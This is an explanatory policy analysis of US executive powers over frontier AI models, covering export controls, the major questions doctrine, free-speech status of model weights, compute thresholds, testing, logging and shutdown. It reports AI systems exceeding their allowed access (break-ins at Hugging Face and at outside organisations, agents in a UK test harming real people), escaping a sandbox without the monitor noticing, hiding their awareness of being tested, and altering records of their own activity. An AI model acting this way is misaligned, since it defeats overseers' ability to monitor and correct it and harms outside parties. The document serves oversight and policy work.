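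Uncertainty also extends a designation's effect beyond its legal reach. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor may decide that stopping is cheaper than proving which of its teams used Claude on which project. The government could therefore get much of the effect of the boycott that its own lawyers declined to defend.

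If the full court adopts reasoning closer to Lin's, the government could still set terms, choose another supplier and let a contract end, as any customer can. To exclude a company as a security risk, it would need evidence about that company's conduct or technology, and it would normally have to hear the company's answer first. The institute's idea of barring contractors from dealing with companies that ignore safety conditions would also look riskier. Officials would at least have to base it on the Procurement Act and a published rule, since Hegseth's version had no statutory basis.

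An agency that wants its terms to hold under either outcome should try less intrusive measures first, because it may have to explain why they failed. One such measure is the rule in NSPM-11, signed three months after the designation, that bars suppliers from altering military AI without approval. This rule addresses much of the risk described in Michael's memo without labeling any supplier an adversary.

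The government's leverage also shrinks as a model becomes more useful to it. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. Lin cited this as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The episode also suggests that a developer with the best cyber defense tool can refuse some terms and expect the government to resume working with it.

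### Terms for foreign investors

The government can also set terms when a developer takes foreign money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies, reviews certain foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. It can negotiate conditions, or recommend that the president block or reverse a deal. By the institute's count, presidents blocked six deals between 2012 and early 2024. All involved Chinese buyers, and three involved companies that made chips or chipmaking equipment.

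In 2018 Congress widened the committee's jurisdiction to cover some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data. Several frontier developers have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds. The committee could let such a fund invest on condition that it has no access to model weights, no board seat and no say in security decisions. Those conditions can last for as long as the fund holds its stake. In 2025 Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel only after the companies accepted a security agreement that gave the government a "golden share", with a veto over some business decisions.

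A developer funded only by domestic investors never comes before the committee. When the committee does review a developer, it can address only risks that arise from the foreign investment, so officials could use the review to keep an investor away from a dangerous model but not to make the model safer.

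## Where existing powers fall short

A president's powers over frontier AI can fall short in three ways. First, sometimes no statute covers the action. For example, no federal law clearly lets an official delay a model that a company releases only to Americans. Second, a statute may cover the action but a court could disagree, as with the June letter to Anthropic. Third, some powers are legally sound but slow to use. The federal government needed nearly five months to set up its antitrust-protected agreement on medical supplies in 2020, and an AI developer could release a new model in that time.

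The remedies differ too. Only Congress can grant a power the president lacks. Where a power is legally doubtful, lawyers can sometimes make its use defensible by writing a narrower order or choosing a better statute, if they know how judges will test it. A power that is slow to use may only require officials to finish the paperwork in advance.

### The major questions doctrine

Courts use the major questions doctrine to interpret statutes. When the executive branch claims a power of great economic and political significance, it has to show that Congress clearly granted that power. A vague phrase that could be read that way isn't enough. Chief Justice John Roberts gave three examples in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026):

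- A law let the secretary of education "waive or modify" rules on student loans. The Biden administration relied on it to cancel $430 billion of debt.
- A law let the Environmental Protection Agency identify the "best system of emission reduction". The agency relied on it to force a nationwide move away from coal power.
- A law let the workplace safety agency ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". The agency relied on it to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.

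The government lost all three cases. The justices considered the size of the claimed power, whether anyone had used the law that way before, and whether Congress usually grants such powers explicitly and with limits.

A presidential order that banned training very large AI models without a license would very probably fail if it relied on the DPA's power to "allocate" facilities. The dictionary definition of "allocate" might support the order, but little else would. No president has used the allocation power to license a technology, and the order would control one of the country's most valuable industries. When Congress wanted licenses for nuclear reactors, it passed a law that required them.

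A mandatory safety review would also be hard to defend. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act as possible grounds for one. They concluded that the DPA was an unlikely basis, and that IEEPA and the Communications Act would need stretched readings that courts would probably reject.

An order to hold back one model for a month is a closer case. It would involve far less money than canceling student debt, so government lawyers could argue that it raises no major question. But judges look at the power the government claims as well as how it has used that power so far. A reading of "allocate" that lets the president stop one model for a month would presumably also allow stopping every model for years. The order would be easier to defend if the statute behind it had its own time limit or a specific trigger.

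### The tariff ruling and the word "regulate"

*Learning Resources* concerned tariffs, but it is the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on emergency economic powers. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The government argued that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the importation of foreign property includes the power to impose tariffs. The Court rejected that argument 6–3 on February 20, 2026.

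The majority accepted that "regulate" is a broad word. It quoted a dictionary definition that includes controlling something and directing it "by rule or restriction". But it held that the word doesn't ordinarily include taxing, and gave several reasons:

- The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.
- IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government's reading would therefore have made part of the law unconstitutional.
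- "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the provision, along with others such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit". None of the others raises revenue, and if "regulate" covered everything, the other eight would be "wasted ink".
- No president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in the half century since Congress passed it.

The ruling leaves most plausible uses of IEEPA on AI intact. If the Treasury forbade American developers to serve a foreign hacking group, it could rely on the statute's power to "prohibit". If it required a license before a developer sold access to customers in a hostile country, it could cite the president's authority under IEEPA to act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". But if officials demanded a share of the developer's foreign revenue in return for the license, they would be raising money, and the ruling would be a serious obstacle. The Court declined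 to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports, so some of these conclusions could change.

The majority's method of reading a word by its neighbors could hurt the government under other statutes. Section 705 of the DPA lists "inspection" alongside reports, records and testimony, which favors the narrow reading that inspection doesn't include testing a model. Ball and Frazier similarly conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities."

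Six justices agreed on the result, but only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They said it has no exception for emergency statutes, because officials can use an emergency as a pretext. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld the tariffs, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs.

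For AI, this split suggests that a president is safer using a statute aimed at foreign threats. The dissenters have supported the doctrine in domestic policy cases, so as many as six justices might demand clear authorization for an order requiring a license to release a model in the United States. Perhaps only three would demand it for an order limiting foreign access. The three justices outside that group of six could still reject either order on an ordinary reading of the statute.

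There is also disagreement about how the doctrine applies to export controls. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) follows Gorsuch's approach and asks whether the president would have any power without the statute. For tariffs the answer was no, and for civilian exports it is also no because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. For military technology, a president could claim some authority as commander in chief.

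A frontier model is difficult to classify under this approach because the same model might write a school newsletter and find flaws in a missile system's software. Government lawyers would stress its military uses, and a letter that limited only those uses would support their argument better than one that cut off every foreign customer. Barrett's approach is less predictable because she reads the statute's words together with its history and context.

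### Who decides what a statute means

Many disputes over AI will be too small to trigger the major questions doctrine. The government used to have an advantage in these cases because, under Chevron deference, courts generally had to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

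If the Commerce Department issued a rule under section 705 that defined "inspection" to include testing a model, its lawyers would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of the statute. Before *Loper Bright*, they would have needed to show only that it was reasonable. Commerce would keep some latitude over whether an inspection was needed, because the section covers information that is "necessary or appropriate", and Congress can still use such words to leave a judgment to officials.

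It's less clear how much *Loper Bright* changes for export controls. The Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted BIS from that act's judicial review provisions. The disputed word in the Anthropic case, "release", is also in BIS's own regulations, and courts still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rules. But BIS had told companies for years that remote use of software was not an export, and judges are reluctant to defer to an agency that changes its position without warning.

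### Are model weights speech?

Even a clear statute can't authorize an order that violates the First Amendment. Suppose a developer plans to post the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and Commerce sends a letter forbidding it. The developer would argue that the government was censoring a publication. A court would have to decide whether posting weights is speech and, if it is, whether the government has a good enough reason to stop it.

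The developer would first cite the encryption cases. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the program or a paper describing it, because export rules covered encryption. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

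That victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. But other courts adopted similar reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protected encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

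Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't protect weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but even an expert can't tell what weights mean by reading them, and the main use of weights is to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein also quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*: a padlock teaches people how padlocks work, but giving someone a padlock still isn't speech.

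The Third Circuit's ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) supports this view. A company that distributes files for 3D-printing guns challenged a state law against giving such files to unlicensed people. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because its complaint didn't show what its files expressed. Everytown Law, which welcomed the ruling, notes that it puts the burden on the person claiming protection, and that a possible expressive use is not enough.

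The question remains open nationally. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates, or only code with further signs of expression. An AI developer might also write a better complaint than the gun company did, by describing scientists who study published weights to learn how models work and saying that it posts weights for that purpose. The government would answer that most people download weights to run the model.

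EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued during the Anthropic dispute that controls on AI models raise the same concerns as the old controls on encryption. People now need these models to write, research and build software, so restricting access to them restricts what people can say. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules, but considers export controls especially easy to abuse.

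Even Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. The government can't ban a video game just because no human can read the file that runs it, and a restriction on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. In 2024 Rozenshtein thought this mattered little, since most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. But the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw cloud models, so it affected users' ability to speak and learn more directly than a ban on posting weights would have.

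If a court did treat weights as speech, the government could still win. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California safety bill in 2024, predicts that judges would apply intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and its rule can't restrict speech more than that interest requires. Preventing a pathogen from killing thousands of people is plainly important. The government may have more trouble showing that the order would help, because if people can already download an equally capable model, restricting publication would do little good.

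### When a safety rule covers what a model says

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do. Barthold (2026) makes two arguments in *AI + 1A* for protecting the answers. One is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda. The other is that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse, much as a newspaper decides what to print.

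Courts may not accept either argument. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined in 2025 to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the chatbot company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The case later settled. Lawfare's article argues that a model's answers are usually not anyone's expression, because it is built to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither its developer nor user knows or believes.

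Barthold seems right that users' rights don't depend on a human author. A law against chatbots criticizing the president would be unconstitutional, as the Lawfare article also says, even if nobody could identify the speaker. But users' rights don't protect every answer. If a rule barred chatbots from giving users working instructions for a biological weapon, officials could defend it as a limit on helping people commit crimes.

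A president who mixed safety with politics would face more problems. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of its release. The developer might comply rather than sue, and the public would never learn why the model had changed. Specifying exactly which capability a safety order covers makes such a demand harder to hide.

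### The rule against prior restraint

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before anyone can hear it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes two types that matter for AI.

A classic prior restraint forbids particular speech in advance. Mark and Scher would put an order classifying AI research in this category, such as one that stopped a scientist from publishing a more efficient training method. Courts presume that such an order is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a permission system for releasing models, even if they decided that models were speech, because the system's procedures would protect developers.

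In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. An "is informed" letter falls well short of this because Commerce doesn't have to go to court at all, and a company that sues can't use the ordinary grounds for judicial review. If weights are speech, a letter that stopped a developer from posting them would be open to a serious First Amendment challenge for this reason alone.

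The government might do better by seeking a court order under the biological weapons laws. It could easily show that the harm would be irreparable, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. Proving that the threat was immediate would be harder, because someone would still have to download the model, obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. Government lawyers would need evidence of how much of that work the model made unnecessary.

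### Powers that arrive too late

Some powers would survive a lawsuit but can't be used in time. An ordinary federal rule takes years to issue. The Commerce Department could draft an allocation order within a week, but an AI agent can break into a company in less time than that. Mark and Scher think the largest obstacle to an approval system for AI models is that agencies' procedures may be too slow for the technology.

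Help for potential victims has the same problem. Ball and Frazier point to a fund that CISA can use to help states and companies find weaknesses and hunt for intruders. It becomes available when a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". They think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. In British government tests, Anthropic's Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

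For this to work, CISA has to hear about the model before criminals can use it. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers voluntarily give the government two or three weeks to test a model before general release. A bank with a large security team could do a lot in that time, but a rural hospital might not finish listing its software. If the developer skipped the tests, both would start preparing on release day.

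Officials can draft orders and agreements in advance, but they can't do much about a danger nobody has told them about. Without a duty to report, other powers can therefore be too slow as well.

### The list of gaps

The table lists the most important missing powers and the closest substitute for each.

| Missing power | Nearest existing power | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents on a continuing basis | DPA section 705 | It best supports one-time surveys, and Congress has renewed it only until December 11, 2026 |
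| Delay a purely domestic release | Export control letters; voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | The letters cover only foreign persons; a developer can decline the review |
| Hold a model that a company uses only internally | The same voluntary review | The 30-day access period is tied to a planned release |
| Act on biological and loss-of-control risks | The classified benchmark; testing agreements with CAISI | The benchmark measures only cyber capability; the agreements depend on consent |
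| Require developers to be able to shut a system down | The rule on controllable AI in NSPM-11, the June 2026 security memorandum | It covers only systems that national security agencies adopt |
| Restrict open-weight models | Export controls; court orders under weapons laws | Published software is exempt from export rules; free-speech law is unsettled; nobody can recall copies |

The most serious gap may be in the coverage of internal models. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that broke into Hugging Face in July, so the access period in the White House order would never have begun. A company can also use an unreleased model for months to write code or do research, and the model may be most dangerous then because testers often remove its safeguards.

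Export controls would add little here, because the company's American staff could continue their work. CAISI could test the model if the company agreed. Officials could use a section 705 survey to ask which models a company was running internally, but the answers might be out of date by the time they read them.

A president acting alone could fix part of the biological gap. Trump chose to limit the benchmark to cyber capability, and he could sign an amendment adding biological design or attempts to evade human control. The National Security Agency would need to hire biologists or let CAISI or the Energy Department run those tests. Officials would learn more about the danger from a broader benchmark, but it wouldn't let them delay a model that failed.

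No federal law requires developers to practice shutting down their systems, and this gap matters even when a company wants to cooperate. An official can ask a developer to stop a system, and a new law might let the official order it, but neither would help if the developer had never worked out how to find and stop every copy. Several days after OpenAI shut down the other versions in its research model's family, it found one it had overlooked.

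For open-weight models, the government has to act before publication, when the free-speech objection is strongest. After publication, it can prosecute people who misuse a model and help potential victims defend themselves. If a foreign company posts the weights from abroad, an American order may have no effect.

### Limits that may be worth keeping

Congress or the courts intended some of these gaps. Congress wrote IEEPA for foreign threats and exempted information from it. The First Amendment is supposed to make it hard for officials to stop a publication. Calling every such limit a gap assumes that the president should have the power.

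EFF and Barthold fear what a government could do with control over the tools people use to learn and write. The Cato Institute (2026) criticized the June letter because such an important decision did not seem to follow any reasoned, transparent and thorough process. These critics can think that a model is dangerous and still doubt that an official with a secret letter will handle it well, especially after a federal judge found that the same administration had punished Anthropic for its speech.

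Ball and Frazier also make a practical case for leaving pre-release testing voluntary. A developer doesn't want to be the company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks, and it knows that refusing could lead to a stricter law. But these incentives are weakest for models a company uses only internally, because the public may never learn they exist. They also do little to restrain a small developer with no reputation to protect.

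The case for keeping a limit on presidential power is strongest where Congress chose the limit deliberately, as with the exemption for information, and weaker where nobody foresaw the problem. When Congress passed the DPA in 1950, it did not consider whether the government should be able to stop a company's internal AI model from breaking into other companies' systems. But filling that gap would mean letting officials supervise private AI research, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects even when a company does it. A power to stop a running system would intrude on research less than a power to approve experiments.

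The dispute over TikTok, which had a Chinese owner, shows how a limit on presidential power can work as intended. After judges blocked Trump's IEEPA restrictions on the app in 2020, Congress passed a law aimed at foreign-controlled apps in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Del Terzo treats this as the constitutional system correcting itself, but the process took more than three years. A dangerous AI model could spread in days, so Congress would have to debate any similar law for AI before a particular model caused concern.

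## Technical requirements an order would depend on

A president's lawful order about a dangerous model can achieve very little if the company can't carry it out or the government can't tell whether it did. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user because it couldn't tell which ones were foreign. In July, OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of a research model they were shutting down, and an official outside the company would have had little chance of finding it.

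Six technical requirements would make orders easier to carry out and to check. OSTP, CAISI and the NSA could write the standards, but only a contract, a voluntary agreement or a law could bind a company to them.

| Requirement | What it consists of | Who could set the standard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying covered models | A rule that lets a company work out whether its model qualifies | OSTP for the general definition; NSA for cyber capability | Disputes over borderline models; keeping tests current |
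| Testing | Tests before a company uses a model internally, and again before release | CAISI; NSA for classified tests | Delay; secure test facilities |
| Logs and incident reports | Records of what a model did, and a deadline for reporting trouble | CAISI | Reviewing the logs; customers' privacy |
| Weight security | Limits on which people and programs can copy the weights | NSA, with CAISI | Slower research |
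| Records of copies | A current list of where each version runs and who can stop it | CAISI | Upkeep; thieves would want the list |
| Shutdown capability | Tested ways to slow or stop a model | CAISI, with OSTP consulting the agencies that oversee hospitals and banks | Drills; backup systems for customers |

### Compute, capability or revenue

Officials could decide which models to cover by the computing power a developer uses in training, by what a model can do in tests, or by the developer's revenue.

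| | Training compute | Measured capability | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company knows | Before training starts | Once there is a model to test | Every year |
| Link to danger | Loose | Close, if the tests work | Very weak |
| How officials can check | Chip counts and training records | Run the tests | Audited accounts |
| What escapes | Efficient models | Models that testers underestimate | Dangerous models from companies with few sales |

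Engineers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, then needs roughly four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 that triggered reporting under President Biden's 2023 order.

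Officials can check this figure against the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. This training run would take the cluster 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. If a company reported half as much compute but had kept the cluster busy for 35 days, officials could ask what else the chips were doing.

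A competitor might train a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text. That takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold, so the competitor would have nothing to report. But its model could be as capable if the competitor chose better training data, used a more efficient method, or let the model reason for longer before answering. The extra reasoning uses computing power after training, when the threshold no longer applies. The competitor could also train its model on a larger model's answers, and the formula would not count the computation that went into the larger model.

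Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion per token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the first estimate. Officials would have to specify which parameters count and whether a company that continues training someone else's model must add the earlier compute to its own.

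Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring in reports on many models that nobody considers dangerous. Training methods also keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need 6 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.5 × 10^25 after three. Any fixed number would need regular review, which OSTP could organize.

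A threshold based on measured capability avoids this problem because it covers a small model that can break into a bank as well as a large one. But people can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, even when they have good information. Anthropic, for example, watches for the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which is hard to recognize because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company facing a costly legal duty at such a threshold would probably dispute the measurement in court.

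The government also shouldn't simply adopt each company's own thresholds, because companies change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be justified, but a company shouldn't be able to end a legal duty by changing its own thresholds.

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, and a revenue threshold would spare start-ups a lot of paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory could train a powerful model before selling anything. The best arrangement would probably use compute to decide who must notify the government early and capability to decide which models need safeguards. Revenue could determine how much paperwork a company has to do, without exempting a small company whose model has proved dangerous.

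### Testing before internal use

A test just before public release comes too late to cover internal use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff heavily used an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. An unreleased model was also responsible for one of the break-ins at outside organizations that Anthropic disclosed in July.

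Officials would have to define when internal use begins, because developers save many versions of a model during training and nobody could fully review every one. A reasonable starting point would be when staff first let a version act on systems that other people depend on, for instance by changing the company's shared code. CAISI could run a short test at that point and a longer one before release.

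Companies already do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which all four companies took part. A requirement would extend such checks to companies that would not volunteer.

Testers also need enough access. In black-box testing, they give a model tasks and observe what it does, while in white-box testing they can also examine its internal workings. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for dangers such as deception are losing value because models can increasingly tell a test from real use. But if testers take a copy of the weights, that copy could be stolen too. They could instead work on the developer's own computers. 春夏冬 (2026) reported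 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team.

The government needs secure facilities as well as expert staff, because tests can go wrong. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, which the institute reported in August. Agents in a cyber test went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. It resumed most testing around the start of October. Delay is the main burden for a developer, whose 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 could easily run out during a similar pause at CAISI.

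### How far the tests can be trusted

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a realistic simulation of a company's network has that ability, but one that fails may have had too little time or poor instructions. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

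UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, presents new evidence that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors are usually AI models that review another model's actions and written reasoning so that someone can stop it before it does harm. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

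凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it actually made, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models.

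The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try. It escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

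Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of runs. Its written reasoning showed this, but a model's reasoning doesn't always do so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites British testing in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

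When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, although it won't necessarily behave worse there. Experts disagree about how much weaker the evidence is. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarizes a May 2026 study based partly on 25 expert interviews, reports disagreement over whether scenarios designed to bring out misbehavior produce meaningful evidence at all.

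METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows that much uncertainty can remain after an outside review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their operators' intentions. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their best guess in October was still that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because its safeguards or training had made them safe. That conclusion therefore applies to the July models and may not hold for more capable ones.

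The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR got much more access for another assessment, published in November, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

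CAISI staff can examine trade secrets and classified material, but Congress and the public would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check. CAISI could at least publish what access it had and how confident it was in them.

A president can reasonably act on a test that reveals a dangerous ability, but it would be a mistake to treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe. It would be a bigger mistake to write an order that takes away officials' power to reexamine a model once it has passed.

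### Incident logs and reporting

A useful log records which version of a model was running, who was using it, what instructions it received and which commands it sent to other systems. Investigators need these details to reconstruct an incident, and officials need them to check that a company has complied with an order to restrict a model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the value of keeping logs for a long time. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found some that the search had missed and, in them, a fourth incident, from January. If it had deleted its logs after six months, it might never have found that incident.

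Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no new incidents of similar severity.

Storage is probably a minor cost for a large AI company, since 481 million transcripts at one megabyte each would take up 481 terabytes. Reviewing them is much harder, because a person who spent a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. Companies will therefore have to use AI models to review them, and CAISI should ask how often those models miss incidents that people have already found.

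According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity, so companies should store logs on separate systems that the agents can't change. CAISI could recommend keeping logs of tests and internal use for a long time, and logs of customers' sessions for less time because they may contain medical records or business secrets. It could also recommend a way to preserve particular sessions after an incident.

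A reporting rule has to specify what counts as an incident, how soon the company must report it and which agency receives the report. If the definition is too broad, serious reports will be hard to find among trivial ones. If it covers only actual damage, officials won't hear about near misses.

Companies should check regularly that their safeguards are working, because they can't report problems they haven't noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for cybersecurity specialists, the gap had lasted eleven months, and its discovery changed the company's assessment of some chemical and biological risks.

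### Protecting the weights

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A security standard would limit which employees and programs can read the weights, require encryption of stored copies, and control how much data can leave the servers that hold them.

If those servers can send out only ten gigabytes a day, copying the full weights over the network would take 200 days, which gives the developer time to notice. That limit works well for a research model with few users. But a popular model that gives a billion answers a day, at two kilobytes each, sends out two terabytes daily, which is the size of the full weights. A limit on total traffic wouldn't help there, so the developer would need separate controls on the machines that store the weights.

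The NSA is the natural choice to set the standard because it knows how foreign intelligence services operate. CAISI could turn the NSA's advice into an unclassified version that a start-up can follow. To check compliance, the government could hire specialists to try to steal a dummy file the same size as the model's weights.

One drawback of strict security is that it slows research. An engineer who needs approval for every experiment on the weights will run fewer experiments, including those on safety. Strict security might still be justified for the most dangerous models, since no later order can recover stolen weights. If a developer plans to publish its weights, security matters only until publication, but it still keeps copies from spreading before testing is finished.

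### Records of where copies run

A company ordered to stop a model has to find every copy. Some may be on its own servers and others with cloud companies, outside testers, or customers that run the model in their own secure systems. A good record would list each copy's version, location and purpose, and the person who can stop it at any hour.

The government can't compile this list by itself because private companies own most of the computers. Egan and colleagues put the American share of the world's computing power at 74.4 percent, and the private share of that at almost 94 percent. A developer could compile most of the list automatically by having its software log each new copy as it starts. Officials could then compare the list with the cloud companies' records. A company that wanted to hide internal use might still leave out some machines, so the government would also depend on employees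 to report them.

The record would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government, so it may be safer for each company to keep its own list and show it to inspectors than for CAISI to collect all the lists in one database.

Some copies would remain outside the developer's control. For example, if a president wanted to stop the copies of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, the order would have to go to the Pentagon, because Anthropic can't access those copies. For open-weight models, even a complete record of the developer's own copies would not include the copies held by others.

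### Slowing or stopping a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced after the Hugging Face incident, would require large developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Each action suits a different danger and harms different people, so officials should have options besides leaving a system running or shutting it down.

| Action | When it fits | Who is affected |
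|---|---|---|
| Block an account | A known customer is misusing the model | That customer |
| Cut the model's access to outside systems | An agent is exceeding its instructions | Customers who rely on agents |
| Limit how much work the model can do | The harm grows with the amount of use | Everyone, through delays |
| Go back to an earlier version | The newest version has a serious flaw | Customers whose software needs the new version |
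| Stop every copy | Serious harm is under way and nothing smaller works | Everyone |

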